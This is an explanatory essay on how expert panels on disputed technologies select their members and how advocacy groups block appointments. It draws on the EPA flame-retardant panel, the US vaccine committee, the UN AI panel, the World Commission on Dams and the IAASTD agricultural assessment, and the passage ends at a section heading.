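# How expert panels on contested technologies choose their members when advocacy groups can block them

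## How panel members are chosen and how a choice can be blocked

When governments and international bodies ask a panel of experts to assess the evidence on a disputed technology, rival camps may fight over who sits on it. In 2007 the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's lobbying group, complained to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Deborah Rice, the toxicologist who chaired an EPA review panel on flame retardants, had already spoken out against one of the chemicals. The agency removed her that August and deleted her name and comments from the panel's report, according to Chemistry World's *Letters reveal ACC pushed for 'biased' chairwoman of scientific panel to go*.

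Expert panels may also be called commissions, committees or working groups. The convenor, which sets up a panel and runs the selection of its members, may be a ministry, a UN organ or a development bank. Stakeholder groups are organised interests with a stake in the outcome, such as firms, campaign groups, affected people and governments. Some of these are advocacy groups, which campaign for a position, whether for a public cause or, like the American Chemistry Council, for an industry. An advocacy group can block someone else's choice of member without having a formal right to choose members. Its success depends a good deal on when it intervenes.

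### The steps of a selection

The stages of selection are mandate, nomination, screening, choice, confirmation and replacement, though a convenor may merge or skip some. In the mandate, the convenor sets the question, the number of seats and who is eligible to fill them. Bodies with authority over the convenor can also shape the mandate. For example, the UN General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel on AI by resolution, and the US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires federal agencies to keep a fair balance of viewpoints on their advisory panels.

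Outsiders most often get access to the selection process during nomination and screening. Filling seats on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends vaccine policy to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, historically took about two years, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). Officials contacted a wide range of professional organisations, candidates met detailed application requirements and supplied letters of recommendation, and a steering committee reviewed them in depth. So a medical society could propose someone, or object to a name it had heard about, but the convenor's own people screened the candidates.

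An official or a selection body then chooses the members. Some convenors add representatives of stakeholder groups to the selection body, alongside their own staff. Where the choice must be confirmed, someone else does so. For the UN panel on AI, the Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and the member states made the appointments (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*).

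Replacing panel members reopens the selection process and favours whoever has the power to dismiss them. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the vaccine panel in 2025 and named the first of their successors two days later. A medical society has many chances to question a candidate during two years of outreach but hardly any in two days, which is probably one reason the objections to Kennedy's appointees went to court. Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of the appointees in March 2026. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports the Trump administration's argument that any new member would now probably need the court's approval too. If so, the lawsuit has added a confirmation step that is not in the written procedure.

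### The member as expert and the member as voice

Most disputes over nominees reflect two ideas of a member's role. One is that members are chosen for what they know, so a strong prior commitment or a financial tie counts against them. The other is that members are chosen because a group trusts them to press its concerns, so commitment qualifies them. A campaigner who has spent a decade fighting a technology is therefore a poor candidate under the first idea but an excellent one under the second.

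Convenors often treat panel members both as experts who should be free of conflicts and as people who bring interests with them. The EPA's peer-review handbook did so in a single sentence. It said that reviewers should ideally be free of real or perceived conflicts of interest, or that the agency should balance interests among them, which makes sense only if members have interests to balance. The sentence is quoted in *Coalition letter to EPA re PBDE peer review*, from the American environmental campaign group NRDC (PBDEs are the flame retardants that Rice's panel reviewed).

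Rice's case turned on whether a publicly stated opinion counts as a conflict. She had no ties to industry, according to PBS's *Ouster of Scientist from EPA Panel Shows Industry Clout*, and the Council's charge rested on her public statements about the safety of a flame retardant. She later defended herself against the charge of bias at a congressional hearing, as Chemistry World's *Rice clashes with industry over PBDE safety at Congressional hearing* reported. A toxicologist who has studied a chemical long enough to be useful will usually have formed a view of it, so a rule against stated views favors people who have not looked closely or have kept quiet. The Council's position still has some merit, because a chair who has taken a public stand may find it hard to weigh contrary evidence, and firms whose product is under review have reason to doubt that she will. The handbook also gave the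 EPA the option of keeping Rice and adding a reviewer who disagreed with her.

Dagens PS's *Kritik mot danskt AI-sändebud i EU* reports that about 40 members of the European Parliament objected when the European Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, its special adviser on AI. They demanded to know how the Commission had chosen him and how it would avoid a conflict of interest. One of them, Brando Benifei, asked what would prevent a single industrial company from gaining privileged access to EU policy. Siemens employs people who know a great deal about industrial AI, so Snabe's career there both qualified him for the role and led to the objection.

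A convenor can try to separate independent expertise from the representation of interests by setting up two bodies. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum with members from academia, civil society and industry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The forum gives interest groups an open place to speak, but the choice of experts can still be disputed, because the Commission also sought people with industry experience for the Scientific Panel and somebody has to decide which of them count as independent.

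### Why "personal capacity" does not settle it

The usual remedy is to have members serve in a personal capacity, meaning they take no instructions from an employer, government or movement. The 40 members of the UN panel on AI serve on these terms. One of them, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Even if she follows her own judgement entirely, she draws a salary from a company whose products the panel assesses, and she will have learned much of what she knows there. A ban on instructions does not change members' salaries, shareholdings, research grants or habits of mind.

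Disclosure would let outsiders judge how much members' interests matter. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the UN panel's preliminary report or in the documents on its organisation, though the panel did name its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. They rightly add that this is not evidence of capture. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Serving in a personal capacity does not protect members against such ties, though a tie to a donor is weaker than an instruction from one.

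Convenors undercut the idea that members serve as individuals whenever they count them by origin, and members chosen to balance two sides may well act as sides. Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, chaired a commission on international development from 1977 whose 19 members each acted in an individual capacity. He nevertheless picked nine from the industrialised North and ten from the developing South, because he did not want the Third World members to be in a minority. *A Watershed in Global Governance* (Dubash, Dupar and colleagues, 2001) relays some accounts that the members then quarrelled along that line until one spokesperson from each side took over the negotiation of the final report.

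### Ways to block a choice

Those who dislike a choice, or expect to, have several means of stopping it.

- An individual veto lets its holder strike one candidate and leave the rest of the list standing.
- A group may reject a slate, a full list of members that the convenor puts forward for acceptance or refusal as a whole.
- With an exit threat a group warns that it will leave the process, which works as a veto even where the rules contain none.
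- A category exclusion bars a whole class of people, such as the employees of a regulated firm, whatever the merits of any one of them.
- In a lawsuit the objectors ask a judge to suspend appointments that break the law on how panels must be composed.
- A group that refuses to fill a seat reserved for it leaves a gap that everyone can see in the panel's claim to balance.

The Council's letter about Rice does not strictly fit any of these, because the Council simply asked and the EPA gave way. Much blocking probably works this way, and its force depends on what the convenor fears will happen if it refuses. The same is true of a threat to leave a panel. Dubash and colleagues trace the origin of the World Commission on Dams, on which opponents of large dams sat beside builders, partly to the burden that protest had placed on the World Bank, which led the Bank and some of its allies in finance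 and industry to conclude that they needed a new approach. A convenor has more reason to fear a walkout by a camp that can make decisions difficult from outside than by one that cannot.

Excluding a whole category, by contrast, requires a majority rather than leverage. In 1994 the states, government agencies and non-governmental organisations that make up the World Conservation Union voted down a proposal to create a membership category for industry groups. The vote did not concern any particular firm's record or candidate.

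A lawsuit needs a legal standard, and a judge who accepts the objection must then decide how much to suspend. The medical societies that sued over the vaccine panel asked the court to stop it from meeting at all, while the government argued for suspending only as many appointments as would cure the imbalance. Murphy did neither. He went through the appointees one by one and suspended 13 of 15 on the ground that the appointment process had tainted the whole committee, according to the government's filing, *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). The panel lost its quorum and had cancelled two meetings by October 2026. At the appeal hearing that month, the chief judge, David Barron, complained that the order did not explain why the law allowed this remedy. The order is only preliminary, and the societies describe the appointments as *likely* violations of the Act in American College of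 Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026).

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A blocked or lopsided panel can lose credibility, salience or legitimacy. These terms, the most widely used set, come from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003), a study of when scientific knowledge influences decisions. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on volcanic warnings. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines the terms. Information is credible if it meets scientists' standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, and salient if it bears on what stakeholders need to know in order to decide. It is legitimate if the people who produced it did so fairly and without bias, with regard to the values, interests and concerns of the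 different stakeholders.

Legitimacy in this sense concerns how people produce knowledge, which for a panel begins with who sits on it. In practice, a panel's legitimacy depends on whether those concerned accept that the convenor composed it fairly and that it has the right to speak. Different groups may judge this differently. Rice's removal met the Council's objection but lost the EPA acceptance among other observers. PBS reports that it led some to believe that the industry had influenced the agency and unfairly targeted a scientist.

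Salience, credibility and legitimacy affect one another. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a 2002 working paper by Cash and colleagues, describes thresholds, complementarities and trade-offs between them. Giving a seat to a campaigner or a company may win over one camp but make scientists elsewhere doubt the result, while a panel made up only of specialists may satisfy scientists but lose that camp's support. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, sees the same tension in every body that joins science to policy. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists want freedom from political influence, he writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

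In the vaccine case, Murphy found that at least six of Kennedy's appointees appeared to have no vaccine expertise and that three more had only tangential experience. He reasoned that non-experts could not represent fairly balanced points of view within the relevant scientific community. On that reading, a panel whose members lack expertise loses balance as well as credibility, because the law calls for a range of views among people who know the subject. A panel needs enough expertise and enough balance, and even brilliant members will not make up for an important camp regarding the panel as rigged.

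### Commissions of eminent persons

For much of the late twentieth century, convenors of global commissions chose people whose high public standing was supposed to make the panel acceptable. The Brandt Commission's 19 members included three former prime ministers, a former president and seven former ministers. Apart from one member with media experience and a few with some background in business, all came from government and international bodies. The World Commission on Environment and Development, which the UN General Assembly set up in 1983 under the former Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland, had 23 members from governments, international organisations and universities. It had none from firms or campaign groups, although its mandate included winning the commitment of business and voluntary organisations.

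Campaigners and companies could testify at the public hearings that Brundtland's commission held in eight countries, but they could not choose its members and were not offered seats that they could refuse. The convenors drew on a small circle of people. Sridath Ramphal, a former secretary-general of the Commonwealth, sat on the Brandt and Brundtland commissions and two others, then co-chaired a fifth, the Commission on Global Governance. Government service dominated the backgrounds of all but one of that commission's 26 members.

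Dubash and colleagues judge that most of these commissions had little effect. Governments largely ignored Brandt's proposals, and Brundtland's commission popularised the term "sustainable development" but brought about few concrete changes. Dubash and colleagues do not show that different members would have achieved more, and a call for rich countries to give 1 percent of national income in aid would have struggled whoever signed it. They were also not complete outsiders, because one of the three organisations behind their assessment, the World Resources Institute, sat on the advisory forum of the World Commission on Dams. That commission deliberately broke with the older model by including both pro-dam lobbyists and anti-dam protesters among its 12 members.

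## The World Commission on Dams, 1997–2000

By the 1990s opponents of large dams had made the World Bank, a major lender for such projects, the main target of their campaigns. *Addressing conflict over dams* (Schulz and Adams, 2022), a history of the World Commission on Dams that draws on 91 interviews and written responses, reports that 326 groups and coalitions signed the 1994 Manibeli Declaration, which called on the Bank to stop funding large dams. The signatories also wanted an independent review of the dams it had already funded. The Bank's own evaluation department reviewed 50 of them and concluded in 1996 that the lending should continue. Copies of the review leaked, and the International Rivers Network, a Californian campaign group, published a detailed critique. Then 49 organisations from 21 countries asked the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, for a commission independent of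 the Bank that could "command respect and confidence from all parties".

In March 1997, people affected by dams met in Curitiba, Brazil, and asked for representatives of their international movement to approve and monitor the review's establishment and procedures. This would have amounted to a formal veto over the panel, which they never got. The campaigners later won concessions in the selection of members through bargaining.

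### The Gland workshop

The Bank could not easily bring its opponents to a meeting. One of its officials told Dubash and colleagues that it "couldn't imagine a serious partnership" with the International Rivers Network, so the Bank turned to the World Conservation Union (IUCN), which campaigners trusted more. IUCN required that the meeting be about how to plan for water and energy, rather than how to build better dams, and that all parties attend, from radical activists to conservative businesses. IUCN also asked the International Rivers Network to suggest names, according to Stakeholder Forum's *Example*. The Bank's involvement helped to attract firms, because the Bank underwrote private investment in developing countries.

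In April 1997, 39 people met in Gland, Switzerland, for a two-day workshop. They included staff of engineering companies such as Asea Brown Boveri (ABB) and Harza Engineering, members of professional associations, utility managers and campaigners. The Narmada Bachao Andolan, the Indian movement against dams on the Narmada River, also took part. The convenors mostly invited institutions, which picked their own representatives. Only one national ministry, China's, sent an official, and only two participants were women. Anthony Dorcey, a Canadian academic who facilitated the workshop, spent the first morning letting people vent. Later he had each participant draw someone's name from a hat, talk to that person and introduce them to the room.

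The campaigners had expected to fight for an independent commission, and one was surprised at how easily the others agreed. A senior water expert at the Bank conceded that it "didn't have the moral authority to make these judgements". The participants planned for five to eight commissioners, including an internationally recognised chair, all serving in a personal capacity. They wanted people with suitable expertise and a reputation for integrity and objectivity who would also represent the range of perspectives on dams, including those of affected communities and the public and private sectors. Each member therefore had to be both an independent expert and a representative of one side, and even eight seats were few for the number of groups involved.

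An interim working group of six World Bank and five IUCN staff had six months to find the commissioners. IUCN took the lead because campaigners were uneasy about working with the Bank. The working group was to draw on the Gland participants, now called the Reference Group, for "advice and support", but nobody had settled whether it had to follow the advice. One participant recalled that people went home with different ideas of what they had agreed, and that in some ways they had wanted to leave "before it all fell apart". The vague wording may have helped the workshop end well, but it postponed the decision about who had the final say over the commissioners.

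Dorcey warned the working group about some of this in a report that August. He advised it to agree on criteria and their weights before considering candidates for the chair. He also urged it to seek endorsement from organisations other than the Bank and IUCN, and to talk to groups whose interests the Reference Group did not adequately reflect.

### The dispute over the list

The working group chose the chair first. Kader Asmal, South Africa's minister of water affairs, was acceptable to the dam industry because he had approved a large dam in the Lesotho Highlands project and came from a government concerned with economic development. One industry representative persuaded his board to take part by citing Asmal's credibility. Campaigners disliked his support for the Lesotho dam but respected his record as a human rights lawyer and opponent of apartheid. They accepted him on the tacit understanding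 that the vice-chair would be someone they trusted completely. That post went to Lakshmi Chand Jain, an Indian diplomat and former planning official with roots in social movements.

The working group then proposed ten commissioners, and in October 1997 the campaigners rejected the list as "an insult". They objected that it included no direct representative of affected communities and no active opponent of dams, but several people from the construction industry and from organisations that promoted dams, as well as technical experts whom they considered supporters of dams. They threatened more than once to withdraw, and wrote that leaving all authority over the selection with the working group and Asmal would "flagrantly breach the consensus spirit of Gland". In November Asmal, George Greene of IUCN and John Briscoe, the Bank's senior water adviser, replied that they were prepared to go ahead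 "without the complete consensus we had hoped for in Gland".

Carrying out either threat would have hurt the side that made it. If the campaigners had left, they would have lost the independent review they had wanted since 1994. If the convenors had gone ahead without them, the Bank would have had another study that its critics dismissed, much like the 1996 review. The campaigners were probably in the stronger position, because they could have kept protesting and also attacked the commission as one-sided. A former member of the working group told Dubash and colleagues that the group had assumed it had a mandate to proceed and was surprised when others challenged it.

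The selectors exchanged lists until January 1998. They considered about 60 names, according to a participant whom Schulz and Adams interviewed. That person remembered late-night telephone calls, lasting hours, in which Briscoe said more than once that the process would never work and Asmal told him to give it time. In the end Asmal threatened to resign if the group could not reach consensus. He was the only candidate every camp had accepted, though with varying degrees of confidence, so his departure would have forced them to start over.

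The convenors then agreed to an expanded working group, which added a few people from the interest groups at Gland to the Bank and IUCN staff. A Harza official and a past president of the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), the professional association of dam builders, represented the industry. The expanded group met in Cape Town in late January, about three months behind schedule, and agreed on twelve commissioners. Bretton Woods Project's *Dams Commission Nears Agreement*, a campaigners' notice from the time, reported that the meeting seemed to have resolved many of the key concerns of non-governmental organisations.

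The main change was the addition of Medha Patkar, a founder of the Narmada Bachao Andolan. The campaigners got their member largely because the number of seats grew, from at most eight in the Gland plan to ten on the first list and twelve on the final one.

The Movement of Dam-affected People in Brazil almost left the process during the selection. Its leaders thought that most of the commissioners favoured dams, and they regarded the Brazilian member, José Goldemberg, as an old enemy. They stayed because Patkar's movement was taking part. One leader accepted that the opponents of dams were outnumbered but thought them "so well qualified" that they could still make their case. One member it trusted was enough to keep the Brazilian movement in, without a majority or Goldemberg's removal.

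### Twelve members who were and were not representatives

Four of the twelve commissioners came from campaigning or charitable organisations: Patkar; Joji Cariño, an indigenous activist from the Philippines; Deborah Moore, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund in the United States; and Judy Henderson, an Australian paediatrician who chaired Oxfam International. Thayer Scudder, an American anthropologist, had studied people displaced by dams and had often worked as a consultant to the World Bank. Goldemberg, a professor of energy, had run São Paulo's state energy company while it was building hydropower plants. Donald Blackmore headed the authority that manages Australia's Murray-Darling river basin. Göran Lindahl was chief executive of ABB, which made turbines. An engineer held ICOLD's seat, and Shen Guoyi came from China's Ministry of Water Resources. The other two commissioners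 were Asmal and Jain.

The selectors sought a balance of interests, of North and South, and of men and women. They came close on all three, although four of the five women came from the campaigning side. The geographic spread was weaker. Two members were Indian, two were Australian and, after the ICOLD seat changed hands, three were American. This puzzled people in East and West Africa and the Middle East, where governments also build large dams.

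Officially, every member served as an individual. When Dubash and colleagues asked one commissioner whether she represented a group, she answered, "Yes and no. It's very complex." She felt responsible for presenting a constituency's views but did not consult it about everything she said. Another commissioner had made independence his chief criterion for joining. The members from non-governmental organisations checked with their allies before each meeting to avoid signing anything those allies could not accept. The ICOLD engineer sounded out colleagues in his association, and one commissioner without a clear constituency formed a private circle of advisers who disagreed with him.

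Asmal ran the meetings by "sufficient consensus", a rule he took from the African National Congress. The members began with matters on which they could roughly agree and left the hardest questions for later. No single member could veto the process. A camp that could hold up the list of members by threatening to leave therefore had much less power over the deliberations, though a commissioner could still have resigned or refused to sign the report. Asmal counted on the time the members had spent working together to make them less willing to leave.

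### The dam industry's seats

The campaigners had worked together across borders for years, and they put forward candidates with wide support among environmental, development, indigenous and resettled people's groups. The industry had no comparable network. Many companies had not heard of the commission or did not see what it could mean for their business. One large utility sent a representative to Gland and then took no part until very late in the process. Industry participants told Dubash and colleagues that competition among firms made it hard to form coalitions. Two people from the dam business sat in the expanded working group, but they had no agreed industry position to press.

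The ICOLD seat also caused trouble. Wolfgang Pircher, a former president of the association, attended the commission's first meeting and then withdrew because commissioners did not receive consultancy fees. Jan Veltrop, another former president, replaced him in September 1998. Theo van Robbroeck, who had led ICOLD at the time of the Gland workshop, recalled that civil society had blocked a third former president, Kaare Høeg. If he is right, campaigners vetoed an individual candidate, a power the rules did not give them. The claim rests on his recollection alone, and it is unclear whether this happened before Pircher's appointment or after he left.

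Van Robbroeck also complained that Veltrop "defended our organisation very weakly", and said that most of ICOLD's national committees felt the same. The other commissioners praised Veltrop for his willingness to listen, and some doubted that they would have reached agreement if Pircher had stayed. Some of ICOLD's distrust may be hindsight, because an ICOLD member told Dubash and colleagues of the association's doubts only late in the process, after Veltrop had shown how open he was to other views.

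Lindahl's position weakened for a different reason. During the commission's life ABB pulled out of the Bakun dam in Malaysia, partly under pressure from campaigners, and by late 1999 it had given up much of its hydropower business. Other industry representatives no longer thought him their best spokesman. He offered to resign in favour of someone such as a senior representative of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, but Asmal and the remaining commissioners refused because they did not want to disturb their working relationships. Lindahl stayed on but took little part, and the head of ABB's environment division replaced him at the last meeting. ABB's withdrawal would have made him a better member of a panel of disinterested experts, but the dam builders had expected him to speak for them and saw it as a loss.

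### The World Bank and the governments

The working group never considered a World Bank official for the commission. Campaigners had called for a review independent of the Bank, which they thought was too deeply invested in dams to judge them. Dubash and colleagues believe that the main anti-dam organisations would have left and publicly attacked the process if an official had joined. This prospect was enough to keep Bank officials off the commission without anyone having to make a threat. A seat might have made the Bank more willing to accept the findings, but Dubash and colleagues call this possibility tenuous and doubt that an official could have spoken both as an individual and as the Bank's implied spokesman.

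Governments had little say in the selection, although several commissioners had government careers. Patrick McCully, who led the campaign for the International Rivers Network, considered governments' limited role vital. He wrote in *The Use of a Trilateral Network* (2001) that a bloc of dam-building nations such as Brazil, China and India in the Reference Group would almost certainly have destroyed the chance of a "progressive report". Dubash and colleagues largely agree, arguing that more government involvement would have shut out campaigners and social movements, whose main quarrel was with government water and energy policy. The selectors therefore could not have satisfied everyone by adding more people.

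China's member, Shen, was the first to leave the commission. She took part less and less during the second half of 1999 and formally resigned early in 2000. Her government gave no official reason at the time. Dubash and colleagues suggest that it had become uneasy with the range of views on the commission. People interviewed by Schulz and Adams also mentioned the sensitivity of the Three Gorges Dam, then under construction, and a change of government that shifted the ministry's priorities. In 2001 Chinese officials told the World Bank that the commission had been biased towards rich countries, anti-dam activists and "extreme environmentalists", and that China had withdrawn in 1998. That date conflicts with the other accounts, but it may be when Beijing lost interest.

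Asmal asked China for a replacement and received no answer. Achim Steiner, the commission's secretary-general, who had helped organise the Gland workshop while at IUCN, became a full member instead. This brought the commission back to twelve members but left it with none from China, the world's most prolific dam builder. Critics later cited China's absence to argue that the commission leaned towards the North.

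India had two members and was no happier. Officials of its Central Water Commission regarded both as opponents of dams and thought the government should have had a larger role in choosing them. Patkar was indisputably an opponent. Jain's position was less clear-cut because he was serving as India's High Commissioner to South Africa and had sat on its Planning Commission, but he had also been active in the anti-dam movement and had worked closely with Patkar. The officials therefore had a point about the two Indians, even though the commission as a whole included engineers and planners who supported dams. The selectors had balanced the panel globally, but the officials judged it by its Indian members. A third Indian might have satisfied them but would have worsened the regional imbalance.

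The Indian government barred the commission from holding its first regional consultation in India because of the dispute over the Narmada dams, so the commissioners moved it to Sri Lanka in December 1998.

### The Forum and the staff

The Gland participants had also asked for a consultative group, and they became the core of a 68-member advisory Forum. The commission, with help from its staff, invited the rest. The organisers divided the Forum into ten categories rather than the usual three of governments, business and civil society. Dubash and colleagues give each category's share as follows.

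| Category | Share of the Forum |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental organisations | 19% |
| Research institutes | 15% |
| Affected peoples' groups | 10% |
| Private firms | 10% |
| Multilateral agencies | 10% |
| Bilateral aid and export credit agencies | 8% |
| Government agencies | 8% |
| Utilities | 7% |
| International associations | 7% |
| River basin authorities | 6% |

The finer division gave displaced communities seats apart from the campaign groups that often spoke on their behalf, and it separated turbine makers from the utilities that run dams. Industry representatives and campaigners still disagreed about whether the Forum was balanced. Industry representatives saw a bias towards campaigners, who together with affected people's groups held 29 percent of the places, against 23 percent for firms, utilities and river basin authorities. Campaigners counted aid agencies, development banks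 and government bodies as part of a pro-dam establishment, which by their count held 49 percent. Women had one dedicated place, for the DAWN network, and most of the organisations invited under other headings sent men.

The Forum met three times, once after the report was published. It advised the commissioners, but its members could not block a commissioner or a conclusion, and many complained that they never saw a draft or an interim summary of findings. The commissioners feared that sharing even interim results would stall their negotiations. Dubash and colleagues defend the decision to keep the final draft closed but think that an interim document would have softened the hostile reactions that followed. Fundraising also had a small effect on the Forum's membership. A multilateral organisation, a government agency and a private firm reported joining after the commission asked them for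 money, although payment was not a condition of membership.

The rival camps watched the appointment of staff almost as closely as that of commissioners. Campaigners again did the most to find candidates and urge them to apply, and industry again got involved late. Afterwards campaigners complained that too many of the senior staff came from mainstream development agencies, while industry pointed out that several had worked for IUCN. Staff appointments mattered because the staff drafted much of the final report and found consultants through their own contacts.

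### How the report was received

All twelve commissioners signed the report, *Dams and Development*, published in November 2000, though Patkar added a comment that its scope was too narrow. They found that large dams had brought considerable benefits but had often done unacceptable harm to displaced people and the environment. They proposed 26 guidelines for future projects, one of which would have required the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples.

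Most international campaign groups welcomed the report and pressed lenders to act on it at once, arguing that commissioners from every camp had signed it. The International Rivers Network published a handbook, *Citizens' Guide to the World Commission on Dams* (Imhof, Wong and Bosshard), in which other contributors gave advice on using the report in campaigns. A minority of activists felt betrayed. Philip Williams, who had founded the International Rivers Network, recalled in *Poor are sold down the river* (2000) that activists had disagreed from the start about whether to cooperate with the Bank. He called the commission's failure to reject large dams outright "an unacceptable compromise". The presence of trusted members had kept the support of most of the movement, but not all of it.

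Briscoe, who had helped to put the commission together for the Bank, became its best-known critic. In *Overreach and Response* (2010), he accused anti-dam groups of blackmail during the selection and described the commission as "heavily stacked with anti-dam activists". He admitted that he had accepted this at the time because he expected some excellent professionals and politicians to provide a counterweight. In his view, they failed because they were novices. Asmal and others took "guidelines" to mean advice, he argued, while the campaigners and the secretary-general knew that the word has the force of a rule at the World Bank. After the launch, Asmal insisted that he meant guidelines "with a small 'g'". Briscoe replied that the text was what counted, and that its chapter on guidelines used "compliance" more than 60 times.

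Briscoe's charge that the commission was stacked depends on who counts as an activist. Four of the original twelve members came from campaigning or charitable organisations. A sceptic could add Jain and Scudder to make six, and might also add Steiner, who later took China's vacated place. The Brazilian movement thought most of the same people favoured dams. Briscoe's point about experience is harder to answer because it does not depend on the count. A panel with equal numbers on each side may still be lopsided if only one side understands how others will use the result.

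Briscoe also objects on principle. He argues that governments answer to all their citizens and campaign groups only to fellow advocates, so a panel that sidelines governments has no business setting conditions for them. He quotes McCully, who described the commission as a continuation of the anti-dam movement "by other means", as proof that this was intended. The argument is strongest where voters can remove the government that builds a dam. His claim that every state is accountable, elected or not, is much weaker. He also doesn't address why campaigners wanted a seat. Briscoe himself grants that too many projects neglected the people they displaced, and those people had often faced opposition from their own government.

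After the launch, Wolfensohn sent Briscoe and a colleague to ask governments for their views. Briscoe reports that all of them objected. China complained that the panel was biased, and India complained that the panel had ignored its government's views and data. Brazil feared that the guidelines would paralyse the financing of new dams if the Bank made them compulsory, Nepal thought nobody could implement them, and Ethiopia found the conclusions unacceptable for countries that had not yet tapped their rivers. A differently chosen panel might have answered the Chinese and Indian complaints, but it would have had to write different guidelines to satisfy the other three governments.

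Briscoe's critics accused him of pressing governments into these positions, a charge he calls laughable. Some support for him comes from a letter to Asmal by Ramaswamy Iyer, an Indian critic of dams who had written a country study for the commission. In the letter, which Briscoe quotes, Iyer described a meeting he had attended in Manila, where officials from Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam and other countries called the report biased and the final consultation inadequate. The Bank endorsed the commission's broad values and priorities but refused to comply with the 26 guidelines, partly because it thought prior consent amounted to a veto over the state. Germany and the European Union, however, adopted the recommendations as a standard.

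Industry felt badly represented, and the launch added to the grievance. Journalists rang industry members of the Forum for comment before those members had seen the report, while campaigners already had a leaked copy. ICOLD, the International Hydropower Association and the main irrigation association criticised the commission's case studies as unrepresentative. The industry was partly responsible for its weak representation, because firms had organised late and had not united behind their nominees. Better nominees might have changed the text, but they would not necessarily have won the industry's support, since Veltrop signed the report and his own association still attacked it.

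The hydropower industry had little influence over the choice of commissioners. The International Hydropower Association later worked on better procedures for planning dams and wrote its own assessment protocol.

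## The agricultural assessment that industry left, 2003–2008

The dam industry organised too late to have much say over the dams commission, but companies acted sooner in the dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2001 they asked the World Bank for a study that would lead to a clear statement of the Bank's position on controversial farm technologies, especially GM crops. *Independent Evaluation of IAASTD* (Elliott, Trigo and colleagues, 2009), written for the Bank, describes how the request grew into something much broader, the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD). The industry's trade association had withdrawn by the time the assessment ended in April 2008, when 57 governments approved a report that did not back GM crops as a remedy for hunger.

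### How the question changed

Campaigners who met in 2002 feared that biotechnology companies would dominate a World Bank study and get an uncritical endorsement of GM crops. They decided to take part anyway because they thought they could widen its scope from inside. A Bank vice-president promised them a broad look at agriculture and said they would have every right to walk away if the process was not fully open. They also trusted the likely director, Robert Watson. He was a British chemist who had been the Bank's chief science adviser, and governments had voted him out as chair of the UN's climate panel.

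During 2003 an international steering committee held eleven consultations with more than 800 participants, according to IAASTD's *Preface*. The mix of participants varied considerably between meetings. *Global Engagements with Global Assessments* (Scoones 2008), a study of the assessment from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, examines the two African consultations. About 50 people came to Nairobi in January, mostly from government departments and international research centres. An industry-funded group that promotes GM crops sent people, but campaign groups seem to have been absent. About 70 people came to Addis Ababa in June, including farmers' organisations and campaigners, though one campaigner complained that scientists "who smelled funds" did most of the talking.

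The steering committee made its most important change in Cork that same month, when it added "knowledge" to "science and technology". Companies had associated the word with intellectual property, but the committee took it to mean all types of knowledge, including what farming communities have learned over generations. Elliott and colleagues report that social scientists saw this as an important win. The change gave them grounds to be included as authors, and the organisers had to accept evidence that had not been peer reviewed, since little traditional knowledge has been.

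In Nairobi in September 2004, governments endorsed a plan to assess how agricultural knowledge, science and technology could reduce hunger and poverty, improve rural livelihoods and support sustainable development. Seven bodies sponsored the assessment: the World Bank, the World Health Organization, the Global Environment Facility, and the UN's agencies for food and agriculture, development, environment, and education and science. CropLife International, the trade association of the pesticide and biotechnology firms, helped pay for it. The companies had wanted an assessment of one set of technologies, but in this one GM crops were one option among many.

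### Sixty seats on the bureau

The governments put a bureau of 60 members and two co-chairs in charge of author selection and much else between plenary meetings.

| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Governments | 30 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 6 |
| Private firms | 6 |
| Producers' groups | 6 |
| Consumers' groups | 4 |
| International and research institutions | 8 |

North America and Europe held nine of the government seats, sub-Saharan Africa six, Asia and the Pacific six, Latin America five, and Central and West Asia and North Africa four. The co-chairs were Judi Wakhungu, who directed a policy institute in Nairobi, and Hans Herren, a Swiss entomologist.

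Firms and campaigners thus had equal numbers, but the categories were a poor guide to members' views on GM crops. The non-governmental organisations included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Pesticide Action Network, and the firms included Syngenta, a maker of seeds and pesticides, and the food company Unilever. The producers' seats went to a general federation of farmers and to the international organic farming movement, which had good reason to side with the campaigners. The institutions included the World Conservation Union and the CGIAR, a network of crop research centres with some prominent supporters of GM crops. Elliott and colleagues thought that international advocacy groups were strongly represented and farmers' organisations underrepresented.

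If the bureau could not agree, only its government members could vote, after hearing the others. The other members had more power over the choice of authors. After voting on lists of candidates, the bureau approved each chapter team unless members objected, and four objections with reasons were enough to reject a candidate. The firms and the campaigners held six seats each, so either group could have vetoed a candidate on its own. Some of the company members later left the bureau, largely for personal reasons, and nobody replaced them. If fewer than four remained, the firms could no longer block an author by themselves.

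### Finding 400 authors

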